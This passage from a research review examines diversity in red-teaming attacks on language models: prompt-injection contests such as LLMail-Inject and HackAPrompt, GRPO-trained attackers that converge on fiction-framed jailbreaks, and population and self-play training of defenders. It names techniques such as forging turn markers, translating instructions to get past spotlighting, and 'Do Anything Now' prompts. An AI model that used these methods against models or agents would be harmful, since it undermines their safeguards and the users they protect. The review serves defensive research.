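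Setting a separate limit for each sentence makes sense because some sentences can be reworded far more freely than others. But the method's statistical guarantee covers only paraphrases from the same generator. A person could still use the old technique in a sentence that GPT-4o mini would never have written. The blocklist was therefore mainly an attempt to stop people from reusing templates.

| | First phase | Second phase |
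|---|---|---|
| Participants | 621 | 218 additional |
| Sub-levels | 40 | 24 |
| Submissions | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| Distinct prompts | 169,598 | 38,497 |
| Distinct prompts as a share of submissions | 46% | 42% |
| Distinct prompts that triggered the email tool | 15% | 10% |

Over the two phases, 839 participants submitted 208,095 distinct prompts. More than half of all submissions were exact repeats, and the share was slightly higher in the second phase. Contestants often tried one prompt on several sub-levels, or sent it again because the models' replies varied at random. The blocklist stopped them from reusing old winning prompts, but they could still reuse whatever they wrote during the second phase.

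The leading teams' accounts suggest that their main technique also survived. All three published accounts from the first phase describe forging the special markers that separate turns in a conversation, so that the model would read part of the email as a new request from the user. In the second phase, the organisers removed special tokens from the input and blocked old sentences. One leading team then imitated the markers around a tool's output, and another used ordinary tags to imitate the user's message. Both attacks still used forged markers, though the wording had changed. These are only five accounts, all from successful teams, so less successful contestants may have explored more widely.

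Detection results also suggest that the attacks changed between the phases. The original text classifier caught 60% of the attacks that triggered the email tool in the first phase and 43% of those in the second, while the original version of TaskTracker improved from 76% to 90%.

These changes can't be attributed to the blocklist alone. The organisers also updated the classifier and TaskTracker, rewrote the judge's instructions, gave the assistant new defensive instructions and dropped the two levels that involved a search. New teams joined, and at least one of the leading teams in the second phase had not taken part in the first. Abdelnabi and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of the individual defences. A cleaner test would apply the blocklist to a random half of the teams and keep everything else the same.

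### The dispute over LLMail-Inject's diversity

Abdelnabi and colleagues present the collection as diverse, but Damianakis and Psounis left this contest out of their main frequency counts because of its near-duplicates. The collection could be diverse and still contain near-duplicates.

The organisers base their case partly on the number of participants and the blocklist, and partly on clustering. They represented each prompt by its words, giving more weight to unusual ones, and used k-means to sort the prompts into 500 clusters. The 20 largest clusters held 1,000 to 3,000 prompts each, so no cluster held more than about 1.4% of the collection. They conclude that even the most common strategies make up only a small fraction of it.

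K-means normally requires the analyst to choose the number of clusters in advance, so the 500 was presumably a setting, not a measure of how many strategies exist. The clusters also follow vocabulary more than technique. One leading team translated its instructions into Japanese and Chinese to get past spotlighting, and the clustering could easily separate those translations from the English originals.

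The organisers also used HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters without needing the number of clusters in advance. It found 198 clusters and left 92,615 prompts, or 45%, ungrouped, which the organisers take to be unlike any cluster. This is some evidence of variety, but the result can depend heavily on how the text is encoded. When Damianakis and Psounis ran HDBSCAN on one set of 4,663 templates with three encodings, it left 7%, 70% and 81% ungrouped.

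Damianakis and Psounis don't report how many near-duplicates they found. LLMail-Inject has about 45 prompts for every template in their main count, so including them all would have swamped the other sources even if none were near-duplicates. They separately labelled a random sample of 4,000 first-phase templates, and its mix of mechanisms differs a good deal from that of the benchmarks.

A collection of prompts can have no dominant template and still consist mostly of near-duplicates. Suppose the 208,095 prompts came from 500 templates with about 416 variants each. Each template would account for only about 0.2% of the prompts, but almost every prompt would be a near-duplicate of hundreds of others. Treating the prompts as independent attacks would then greatly overstate the evidence.

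The real collection is surely less regular than this, but the contestants' accounts suggest that near-duplicates are common. One leading team had a language model repeatedly rewrite a working email, keeping its structure but changing the words. The team estimated that one in 10 to 15 variants succeeded. Each variant would count as a distinct prompt. The organisers advise splitting the data by team and phase to keep near-duplicates from appearing in both training and test sets.

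The published data include team identifiers and timestamps, so researchers could check this by grouping each team's prompts by template, counting each template once per team, and seeing how many techniques remain. Until someone does, LLMail-Inject is better evidence of variety in wording than of variety in attack techniques.

### Reuse within and between teams

Contestants describe reuse as a deliberate method. The second-place HackAPrompt team called it "prompts recycling". After collecting many prompts for FlanT5-XXL, the team tried all of them on the other challenges. This produced seven-token solutions to two challenges and a hint that helped with a third. In LLMail-Inject, one leading team found that attacks from the first level often worked unchanged on the second. Another said that relying on strong prompts sometimes kept it from exploring alternatives, a drawback we would expect when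 reuse takes little effort.

Submission counts from LLMail-Inject are consistent with this. First-phase teams that eventually beat the text classifier made an average of 157 submissions before their first success on the first level, and between 46 and 55 on each later level. Teams may have spent a long time finding an attack and then reused it with fewer attempts. But the first level was also the hardest for attacks on GPT-4o-mini, and the counts vary enormously between teams, so difficulty could explain much of the difference.

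Ideas can also spread between teams that never see each other's attacks. HackAPrompt had a live scoreboard and a public scoring formula, so contestants could work out the length of a rival's prompt from its score. When one team submitted a 4,042-token solution to the ninth challenge, a member of the second-placed team immediately guessed from its length that it used context overflow. Within a couple of hours, the second-placed team had its own version at 4,043 tokens, which it soon cut to 4,041. Hiding the text of winning attacks may therefore not keep contestants independent if the scoreboard reveals details such as prompt length.

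Better evidence on disclosure comes from outside AI security. In a field experiment published in 2015, the economists Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani ran a programming contest on a computational biology problem. They varied whether programmers could see and reuse one another's solutions during the contest or only after it ended. Disclosure during the contest steered programmers efficiently towards improving existing approaches, but reduced experimentation and narrowed the range of approaches they explored.

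Building on other contestants' work would probably help less in a red-team contest than in a programming contest. A program can keep getting faster or more accurate, so contestants can gain a lot by improving somebody else's. An attack that already works reliably has little room for improvement unless the rules also reward something like brevity or stealth. Contestants who refine a published attack would still have less time to try techniques that nobody has tested.

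## Controlled experiments on a single trained attacker

A trained attacker lets researchers run the controlled comparisons that red-team contests have lacked. They can restart the attacker from the same model, change one setting and record every attempt. In the experiments so far, attackers trained to succeed have gradually settled on a few kinds of attack, often requests presented as fiction. The records also provide some evidence of why this happens, although much of it comes from single training runs.

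### How the training works

The main experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on maths problems. A common earlier method needs a second model to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO instead compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same problem. Tava applied it to attacks in four steps:

1. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 behaviours, or 1,536 in total.
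2. The defender answers all of them, and a classifier marks each answer 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. This success flag is the whole reward.
3. Each attack gets an advantage, calculated within its group of 16 by the formula in the first section, A = (r − μ) / σ.
4. The program picks up to 512 attacks with a nonzero advantage at random and updates the attacker, making the text of successful attacks more likely and the text of failed ones less likely.

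The size of the advantage depends on how many of the 16 attacks worked:

| Successes in the group | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

Early in training, when most attacks fail, training strongly reinforces a lone success. Once most attacks work, it most strongly discourages the few that fail. It therefore discourages an unusual attack that fails alongside 15 familiar successes far more than it reinforces any one of those successes.

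Every token in an attack gets the same advantage A, so a stock opening gains as much as the words that made the attack work. The loss for one token is

−min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) + 0.005 × (e^δ − δ − 1)

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the update. The clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2, so raising the probability of a successful attack's token by more than 20% brings no further gain. The second term penalizes drift from the untrained model, where δ is the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under that model to its current probability. The formula does not reward attacks for differing from one another.

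### The first report of narrowing

Blake Bullwinkel and three colleagues at Microsoft reported the narrowing in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. They trained several attackers to get harmful answers from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. One attacker with 14 billion parameters, limited to a single message, succeeded on 23% of held-out requests before training and 79% after.

They also trained attackers and defenders together, switching between the two every ten steps. With the 14-billion-parameter attacker, this cut the success rate of one standard set of harmful requests against the defender from 18.8% to 4.7%. A set of well-known "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which look quite different from the attacker's own, still worked 24% of the time, down from 39%.

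The evidence of narrowing came mostly from reading samples. The attacker almost always asked for help with a thriller or crime novel, whatever the request. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies, both of which aim to keep the choice of each token random:

- A bonus for randomness in the first five tokens raised the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request from 0.30 to 0.34, but cut the success rate from 84% to 73%. The attacker added documentaries, screenplays and training courses to its novels, but it still presented each request as part of harmless fiction or professional work. A slightly larger bonus made the text incoherent.
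- A method that balances the tokens that increase randomness against those that reduce it left both the embedding distance and the success rate essentially unchanged.

This comparison didn't include an untrained attacker, so it can't show how much variety the training removed. The reward also depended on more than success, including whether the attacker wrote coherently, kept to the request and followed the strategy in its instructions. Rewarding an attacker for following one strategy could narrow its attacks even if rewarding success didn't.

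### Three runs with a success-only reward

Tava repeated the experiment with the success flag as the only reward and no strategies or examples in the attacker's instructions. The attacker was again a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the defender was the much smaller Phi-4-mini. After every two attacker updates, one update trained the defender to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers it had given.

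| After 24 attacker updates | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First-attempt success, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success, after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three attackers therefore lost nearly 40% of the untrained model's spread as they became much more successful. In two runs, though, the attacks first became more varied. Run 1 had an ADR of 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, so anyone who stopped the experiment then could have concluded that training made its attacks more diverse. Run 2 reached 1.66 after two updates. ADR didn't fall below 0.75 until updates 10 to 12.

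Groups with only one success may explain the early rise. They supplied between 45% and 66% of the positive advantage in the first three updates, and their successes could have pulled the attacker in several directions at once, though Tava didn't test this.

The stopping point is a weakness. Tava ended training after 12 rounds, partly because of the budget, but had already seen the results after update 22, when all three runs were clearly below the 0.75 threshold. Stopping at a favourable moment can exaggerate an effect, and Run 1 had earlier recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 in two updates. The final check used newly generated attacks, but 47% to 74% of the texts were the same as those at the previous checkpoint. However, a later run with nearly the same design reached 0.55 after 24 updates, so lucky timing probably doesn't explain much of the fall.

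The mix of techniques changed too. Fictional or hypothetical framing rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Requests for the content in another format, such as a list or a translation, fell from 53% to 16%. An automatic labeller classified the attacks, and no human checked its labels. Attacks also became longer, but fiction's share rose by a similar amount among short, medium and long attacks, so length alone doesn't explain the shift.

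Fiction seems to have become dominant because it worked, not because the untrained attacker already favoured it. In the first three updates it made up only 7% to 8% of all attacks, but 18%, 15% and 11% of the successes in the three runs. The larger fiction's early advantage in a run, the larger its final share, though with only three runs this ordering would occur by chance one time in six.

### Six possible causes

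Tava's follow-up tested six possible causes of the narrowing:

| Possible cause | How it could narrow the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defender adaptation | The defender learns to refuse common attacks, so fewer kinds still work | Not required, may affect timing |
| Success edge | Some attacks work more often for reasons unrelated to training | Present in every arm, source unknown |
| Reward reinforcement | Each update makes successful attacks more common in the next round | Fits most of the records, not tested directly |
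| Cap on training attacks | The random choice of 512 attacks distorts the mix | Ruled out |
| Update size | A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow range | Ruled out as the main cause |
| Measurement | Longer attacks lower ADR without any loss of techniques | Explains part of the fall |

The experiment had three arms, each a single run of 24 iterations from the same starting models and random seed. One trained both sides as before, one froze the defender, and one halved the attacker's learning rate while still updating the defender. Tava had planned 12 iterations and extended the runs after seeing the results at that point.

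| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Share of attacks that succeeded, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Share of attacks that succeeded, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The cap was the easiest cause to rule out. The 512 attacks chosen for each update were about as diverse as all the valid attacks on the same behaviours. In the three earlier runs, their mix of technique families differed from that of all the eligible attacks by only 1.6 percentage points on average.

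Large updates were harder to rule out as a cause of the narrowing. In the frozen arm, the average divergence from the untrained model jumped to 2,562 at the second update, although it was usually below 3. The arms with the largest early jumps also narrowed first, so the jumps may have made them narrow sooner. But the half-rate arm had no such jumps and still lost 29% of its spread.

### What the frozen defender shows

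The attacks narrowed sooner with a frozen defender, and the two arms ended at nearly the same ADR. If the defender's adaptation had caused the narrowing, freezing the defender should have weakened or prevented it. Tava concludes that defender updates delayed the narrowing by about six iterations but did not prevent it.

The estimated delay of six iterations is probably too high. The three earlier runs also updated the defender, and their ADR first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11, hardly later than in the frozen arm. Some delay is still plausible, because all four runs with a changing defender and the attacker's full learning rate had an ADR between 0.70 and 0.89 at iteration 12, well above the frozen arm's 0.50.

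Each arm was run only once, so chance could also explain much of the difference. The co-trained and frozen arms had identical settings until the first defender update, after iteration 2, but their ADR differed by 0.16 by then. Tava's confidence intervals reflect variation between behaviours, not between runs.

The defender was also a weak opponent. Each of its updates took only about 12 optimiser steps, and the attacker's success against it kept rising. In the last four iterations, 57% to 65% of the training attacks in the co-trained arm succeeded. A defender that learned faster might do more than delay the narrowing.

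### Evidence that the reward drives the narrowing

Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. Tava divided the average distance between successful attacks by the average distance between all valid attacks on the same behaviours. The ratio was between 0.70 and 0.93 in every iteration of the three arms, and below 1 at all 72 updates in the earlier runs. The smaller number of successes doesn't explain this, since a random subset has the same average distance as the full set. The successes were already more alike in the first iteration, before the attacker had been updated, and GRPO makes successful attacks more likely.

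If each update replaced the attacker's whole output with copies of its successes, a ratio of 0.8 would halve the spread in about three updates. The real attackers took much longer, so either each update moved them only part of the way or they kept producing new variations. The ratio would also be below 1 in almost any system where wording affects success, so it shows the direction of the reward's effect on the spread but not its size.

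Attacks were also more likely to work if they resembled earlier successes. Tava matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same behaviour in the previous iteration. If the earlier attack had worked, the new one was 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to work. This advantage was about as large with a frozen defender, and it didn't shrink noticeably after a defender update. An attacker can therefore keep building on its past successes even when the defender changes.

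The takeover is clearest in the attacks' opening words. In the co-trained arm, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks in iterations 7 to 11 and in more than 80% in the last four iterations. Late in training, attacks with other openings still worked 52% of the time, compared with 62% for those with the most common opening, so the attacker stopped using many attacks that worked.

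A steady lead of this size is enough to produce a takeover under GRPO. As a simplification, treat all the attacks as one group:

| | Favourite opening spreading | Favourite opening dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks with the opening | 10% | 85% |
| Success rate with it / without it | 35% / 21% | 62% / 52% |
| Average advantage with it | +0.30 | +0.03 |
| Average advantage without it | −0.03 | −0.17 |

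Tava recorded a similar pattern. The favourite opening had an average advantage of +0.07 to +0.28 while it was spreading. Later its advantage was near zero, while the alternatives averaged −0.12 to −0.18. The training signal first reinforces the favourite and later penalises the alternatives, although the favourite's lead in success rate changes little.

However, Tava didn't change the reward or measure whether each update raised the probability of particular successful attacks. If reinforcement worked at the level of technique families, a family that was overrepresented among the successes in one iteration should have grown in the next. The correlations between overrepresentation and growth were only 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01 in the three earlier runs, but 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30 in the three new arms.

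The advantage of certain attacks might also come from the judge. If the classifier is more likely to label an answer harmful when it is written as a thriller scene, the attacker would move towards fiction without having found a weakness in the defender. Nobody has checked the verdicts by hand or scored the same attacks with a second judge.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) provides the missing measurement, but for theorem proving rather than attacks. It used GRPO to train a model to write computer-checked proofs, with 32 attempts per theorem, and compared the probability of each proof before and after training. GRPO was more likely to raise the probability of correct proofs that the model already favoured, and it almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones. The trained model solved more theorems than the original when each had up to 16 attempts, but fewer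 when each had a very large number.

When He, Fried and Welleck changed the reward to favour rare correct proofs, the bias reversed, which is direct evidence that the reward can control narrowing. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a similar bias mathematically, in which the correct answers that were most likely at the start gain the most. A bias towards what was already common doesn't easily explain why fiction, which started out rare, took over in Tava's runs. Fiction's higher success rate explains it better.

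Tava also cites a theory that links falling randomness in a model's output to the covariance between an output's probability and its advantage. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the two in practice, so the theory adds little support.

### Comparing attackers at equal success

At iteration 12, the half-rate arm seemed to have solved the problem, with an ADR of 0.995. But only 16% of its attacks worked, compared with 50% in the co-trained arm. An attacker that has learned little will still have most of its original variety, so Tava also compared the arms at similar levels of success:

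| Share of attacks that succeeded | Co-trained ADR | Frozen-defender ADR | Half-rate ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 70% or more | 0.55 | 0.51 | Not reached |

In this comparison, the half-rate attacker was less diverse than the co-trained one. Slower training had delayed both learning and narrowing. The evidence is thin, with only one to four checkpoints per arm in each of the two lower ranges, but it doesn't suggest that a lower learning rate preserves variety at a given level of success.

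The same problem affects a study that seems to contradict Tava's. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both attacker and defender. Against a fixed defender, 86.3% of attacks used one tactic. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6 instead of 1.9. They conclude that a defender that keeps adapting prevents the collapse.

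However, the self-play attacker became less successful as its defender improved, while the attacker facing a fixed defender stayed highly successful. Some of the extra variety could therefore come from attacks that no longer worked. Liu and colleagues don't appear to compare the two attackers at equal success rates against the same defender.

The self-play model also reasoned privately before writing each attack. When Liu and colleagues removed this step, self-play produced the least diverse attacks of the methods they compared, so a changing defender wasn't enough on its own to keep attacks diverse. Tava's attacker had no separate reasoning step, which might partly explain the different results. The two studies also used different training algorithms, and Liu and colleagues updated the defender much more extensively.

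### How general the narrowing is

All of Tava's attackers were copies of one 14-billion-parameter model writing single messages to one small defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same narrowing against GPT-4.1, so it also happens with larger targets. But like Tava, they used Qwen2.5 attackers and requests from AdvBench, so the shared preference for fiction could come from the attacker model or the requests. Developers have since trained attackers against frontier models, as *AutoPI* (2026) notes, but Tava's results can't show whether those attackers narrow as much.

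Another trained attacker lost much less variety. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that its best attackers' successful attacks were only slightly less diverse than an untrained model's, and that its more successful attackers tended to have more diverse successes. This may not conflict with Tava's results, because ADR also includes failed attacks. Successful attacks are already more alike before training, so their diversity has less room to fall.

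The starting model probably matters too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared models that had been trained differently before reinforcement learning. On a set of school maths problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of one model's original diversity. In another model, which had already lost most of its diversity in earlier training, reinforcement learning increased diversity on most tasks.

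### From one model to a crowd of people

Tava's studies don't cover human attackers, and the results probably apply better to one persistent contestant than to a whole contest. A training update changes everything the attacker writes afterwards, whereas one contestant's success affects the others only if they hear about it.

Tava's successful attacks were consistently more alike than its full set of attacks, but the published contest counts also don't show this pattern. In the IPI Arena, the effective number of strategies was about 14 for both successes and attempts. The Tava measure uses distances between attacks on the same behaviour, while the contest figures use 27 broad labels, so successful human attacks could still be more alike in ways that those labels don't capture.

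The rewards also differ. Tava's attacker returned to the same 96 behaviours in every iteration and got the full reward each time it broke one again. The 2025 challenge's rules didn't allow this, so contestants had less reason to repeat themselves within a behaviour. But the trained attacker also grew more repetitive across behaviours, where the contest's rules did reward reuse. In the co-trained arm, the average distance between attacks on different behaviours fell from 0.23 to 0.14.

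Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing automated attackers with the average contestant, because open contests mix experts with beginners and people who repeatedly submit the same text. A fairer comparison would follow individuals or teams. The released chats from the SaTML contest might allow this if they preserve the order of attempts. Researchers could then check whether attacks similar to a team's earlier successes worked more often and became more common.

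## Training against populations of adversaries

The attackers in *Learning to Attack and Defend* and in Tava's experiments settled on a few kinds of attack even when the defender kept learning. Researchers who train programs to play games have a similar problem, and one common remedy is to train against many opponents instead of one. With language models, this seems to make defenders somewhat more robust, but the evidence that it keeps the attacks varied is weaker.

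### Why one opponent is not enough

Suppose a defender trains only against an opponent that always plays rock. It learns to always play paper, which beats rock but loses to scissors. If it then retrains against scissors, it learns to play rock, which loses to paper. A defender that always trains against its latest opponent can repeat this cycle forever, learning to beat each new opponent without improving overall.

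A game like this is non-transitive. In a transitive game, every strategy has a fixed strength and the stronger one wins, so beating the latest opponent is real progress. Most games mix the two.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* how the same cycle could arise with prompt injection. An agent learns to resist the attacker's current pattern but forgets how to resist an earlier one, so the attacker can return to that pattern and the agent has to relearn the defence.

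### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set out a general way to build up a set of opponents, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). A policy here is a complete way of playing, such as a trained network. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Play each side's policies against the other side's and record the average results in a payoff table.
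2. Use the table to find an equilibrium mixture, the proportions in which each side should use its policies so that neither side could gain by changing its own.
3. Train a new policy for each side against the other side's mixture, drawing an opponent at random for each game.
4. Add the new policies to the table and go back to step 1.

If both sides start with only rock, the mixture is all rock and the best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so the next mixture is all paper and the best response is scissors. Once the table contains all three, the mixture is a third of each. Every response to that mixture scores zero on average, so there is nothing left to add.

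In red-teaming, each row of the table would represent an attacker, each column a defender, and each entry the attacker's success rate against that defender. A new defender would train against a weighted mixture of all the attackers found so far, which should stop it from forgetting old defences.

With exact best responses, this procedure always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. It may have to find every strategy first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Real systems use reinforcement learning for step 3 and get only an approximate best response. Simpler methods differ mainly in the weights. Training against the latest opponent puts all the weight on one policy, while fictitious play weights all past policies equally. Lanctot and colleagues also keep a small weight on every policy, because a response to the equilibrium mixture alone can do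 badly against opponents outside it.

A 2024 survey, *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), cites a red-teaming game for language models among the work in this area.

### Near-copies and effective diversity

A large population can still have little variety. Suppose it has one policy that plays rock, one that plays paper and 98 slightly different ones that all play scissors. A defender that trains against each policy equally often will face scissors 98% of the time and learn to play rock, much as it would against a single opponent that played scissors. Equilibrium weights avoid this by giving the scissors policies a third of the total weight, however many there are, but they can't make up for a strategy that the population lacks.

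Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, propose a measure that ignores copies, called effective diversity:

d = Σ pᵢ pⱼ max(φᵢⱼ, 0)

Here φᵢⱼ is policy i's average result against policy j (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie), p is the equilibrium mixture, and the sum runs over all pairs. If there are several equilibria, the measure uses the most evenly spread one.

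| Population | Equilibrium weights | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0 |
| Rock, paper | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, two copies of scissors | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/3 |

All three strategies together give three winning match-ups, each contributing 1/3 × 1/3 × 1, for an effective diversity of 1/3. The second copy of scissors adds nothing to this total. If each strategy won only 60% of the games in its favourable match-up and lost the rest, φ would be 0.2 and the effective diversity would fall to about 0.07.

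Effective diversity depends on which defenders the attacks break, so it is quite different from the distance between their texts. If two attacks break exactly the same defenders, the second adds no effective diversity, even if they are written in different languages. Attacks that differ by one word can count separately if that word changes which defenders they break. An attack that always fails adds no effective diversity, however unusual its text.

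However, the measure depends on which opponents people have already found. A population of only rock and paper scores zero because paper looks unbeatable until someone adds scissors. The definition also requires a symmetric game, in which both players choose from the same strategies, but an attacker can't play against another attacker. One workaround would be to pair each attacker with a defender and score one pair against another by the difference between their attackers' success rates. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) notes that the field has no consistent definition of diversity, and combines differences in behaviour with differences in results.

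Balduzzi and colleagues also use effective diversity as a training objective. Each policy in the equilibrium mixture trains only against the opponents it already beats or ties with, because training against opponents that beat it can reduce variety. Rock trained against paper, for example, would become more like scissors. They tested the method on two games about dividing limited resources, in which no single allocation beats all others. For the same amount of training, it produced stronger populations than training against the ordinary equilibrium mixture, and ordinary self-play did worst. But when they kept all of self-play's past versions instead of only the last, self-play slightly outperformed training against the ordinary mixture in one game. Keeping old opponents may therefore provide much of the benefit.

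The method has a weakness that could matter for red-teaming. If every opponent has its own narrow flaw, the method will produce a large population of specialists, each with an exploit that works against only one opponent. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) instead adds a separate diversity term when training each new policy.

### Robots and StarCraft

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared training against one adversary with training against several on simulated robots. It illustrates the problem with a single adversary using the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops or changes direction. A second adversary can exploit that lean with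 wind from the south.

In the experiments, adversaries interfered with the robot's movements by adding small amounts to its actions. The adversaries started from different random networks, and nothing rewarded them for being different. In each training episode, the robot faced one of them, chosen at random. The total amount of training was the same however many there were. The researchers then tested the robots with altered friction, averaging over ten training runs:

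| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against several adversaries helped the hopper a lot and the half-cheetah somewhat. For the ant, the differences between one, three and five adversaries are probably too small to mean much.

In a swap test, robots trained with one adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against adversaries from other runs. Robots trained with three adversaries did about as well against unfamiliar adversaries as against their own. A good result at the end of training can therefore be misleading if the robot is tested only against the adversary it trained with.

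The hopper's test results improved with up to three adversaries and then mostly declined, perhaps because each adversary got less training. Vinitsky and colleagues expect that if a system has only one way to fail, all the adversaries will converge on the same exploit.

AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained partly against a population of exploiters, agents trained specifically to beat the main program. An exploiter doesn't have to play well in general, as long as it finds a weakness that the main program can then learn to fix.

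### Go programs and new variants of an old attack

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary won 97% of their games by capturing ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. KataGo is far stronger than any human, but human amateurs beat the adversary, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

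Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to train this weakness away. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier adversaries when it could search a reasonable number of moves ahead.

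KataGo still lost to new adversaries. The ninth adversary won 42% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. The researchers also trained a separate adversary that had never played against the intermediate versions of KataGo. Trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, it won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps per move, but only 4% at 4,096.

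These losses happened because the defence didn't generalise. Forgetting doesn't explain them, since the later versions of KataGo still beat the earlier adversaries. All nine adversaries captured ring-shaped groups, which differed in size, position and the stones inside, but a human would find these differences easy to handle. The separate adversary also captured such groups, although it started from an early checkpoint that didn't yet use this attack. In this report's terms, the defender learned to recognise particular templates rather than the mechanism on which the attacks converged.

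KataGo had another weakness besides the ring-shaped group. Another adversary started from the same early checkpoint and trained against a different version of KataGo. It won 91% of games at 512 search steps by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

Each of the nine adversaries was a further-trained copy of the one before, so they were closer to one lineage than to a varied population. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger set of attacks and mention PSRO as another possible approach. The obstacle is computing power, since training the adversaries had already taken 18 times as much as training the defender.

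### Language models that train against past attackers

Wang and colleagues, at Google, applied the idea to an agent that carries out tasks on web pages while holding a user's private details. The attacker inserts text into the page and wins if the agent leaks any of the details. In each training episode, the agent meets an attacker drawn at random from all past checkpoints, while the attacker trains only against the latest agent. These are the success rates when attackers and agents from different stages met on new tasks:

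| | Agent after 5 iterations | Agent after 10 | Agent after 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker after 5 iterations | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| Attacker after 10 | 41% | 31% | 25% |
| Attacker after 15 | 45% | 42% | 37% |

Each later attacker did better against every agent, and each later agent did at least as well against every attacker. This looks like a mostly transitive game, although training against past attackers may have prevented a cycle. Averaged over four attackers, attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the agent trained with the population, modestly less than the 15% against a version trained without it.

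*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) kept past versions of both the attacker and the agent as opponents. The agents used tools for tasks such as banking and shopping, and the attacker could revise its injections during a task after seeing what the agent did. The main measure was how often the agent finished the task without the attack succeeding. This rate was 51.7% without past opponents, 52.2% or 52.7% when only one side met them, and 54.1% when both did. These figures come from single training runs, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

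A later stage helped far more. Zhang and colleagues ran the saved attackers against two stronger models and trained their own agent to imitate the runs in which those models finished the task safely. Safe completion rose from 55% to 76%, and attack success fell from 26% to 0.2%. Training the same starting agent on examples collected with the saved attackers gave 75% safe completion, compared with 65% for examples collected with fixed attacks. This shows the value of trained attackers that adapt, but not that several are better than one, because no comparison used examples from a single strong attacker.

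They then ran a test like the one that KataGo failed, training an attacker further against the finished agent. Its success rate peaked at 0.6%. But this attacker had the same base model as the agent and had already trained during the earlier stages. On a separate benchmark, where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, 14.1% succeeded against the finished agent, barely less than the 15.8% before the imitation stage. The two tests used different tasks, so their results can't be compared directly, but the higher success rate on the benchmark fits Zhang and colleagues' warning that attackers from other model families might find weaknesses that theirs miss.

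### Whether the attacks stayed varied

The best evidence that variety can last comes from the self-play experiments by Liu and colleagues, which didn't use a population. The self-play attacks had an average embedding distance 17.8% greater than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Their perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is) under the original model was also higher, at 24.7 compared with 8.6. Unpredictable wording isn't necessarily a new technique, but the tactic labels showed that the self-play attacks also covered more tactics.

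Liu and colleagues also prove that if self-play reaches an equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt, as judged by the reward model. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero. If some prompt still drew an unsafe response, the attacker would switch to it, and the defender would then do better by refusing. The theorem doesn't guarantee that attacks will be varied. An attacker that can't win has no reason to vary its attacks, so repeating one failed attack forever could be part of an equilibrium.

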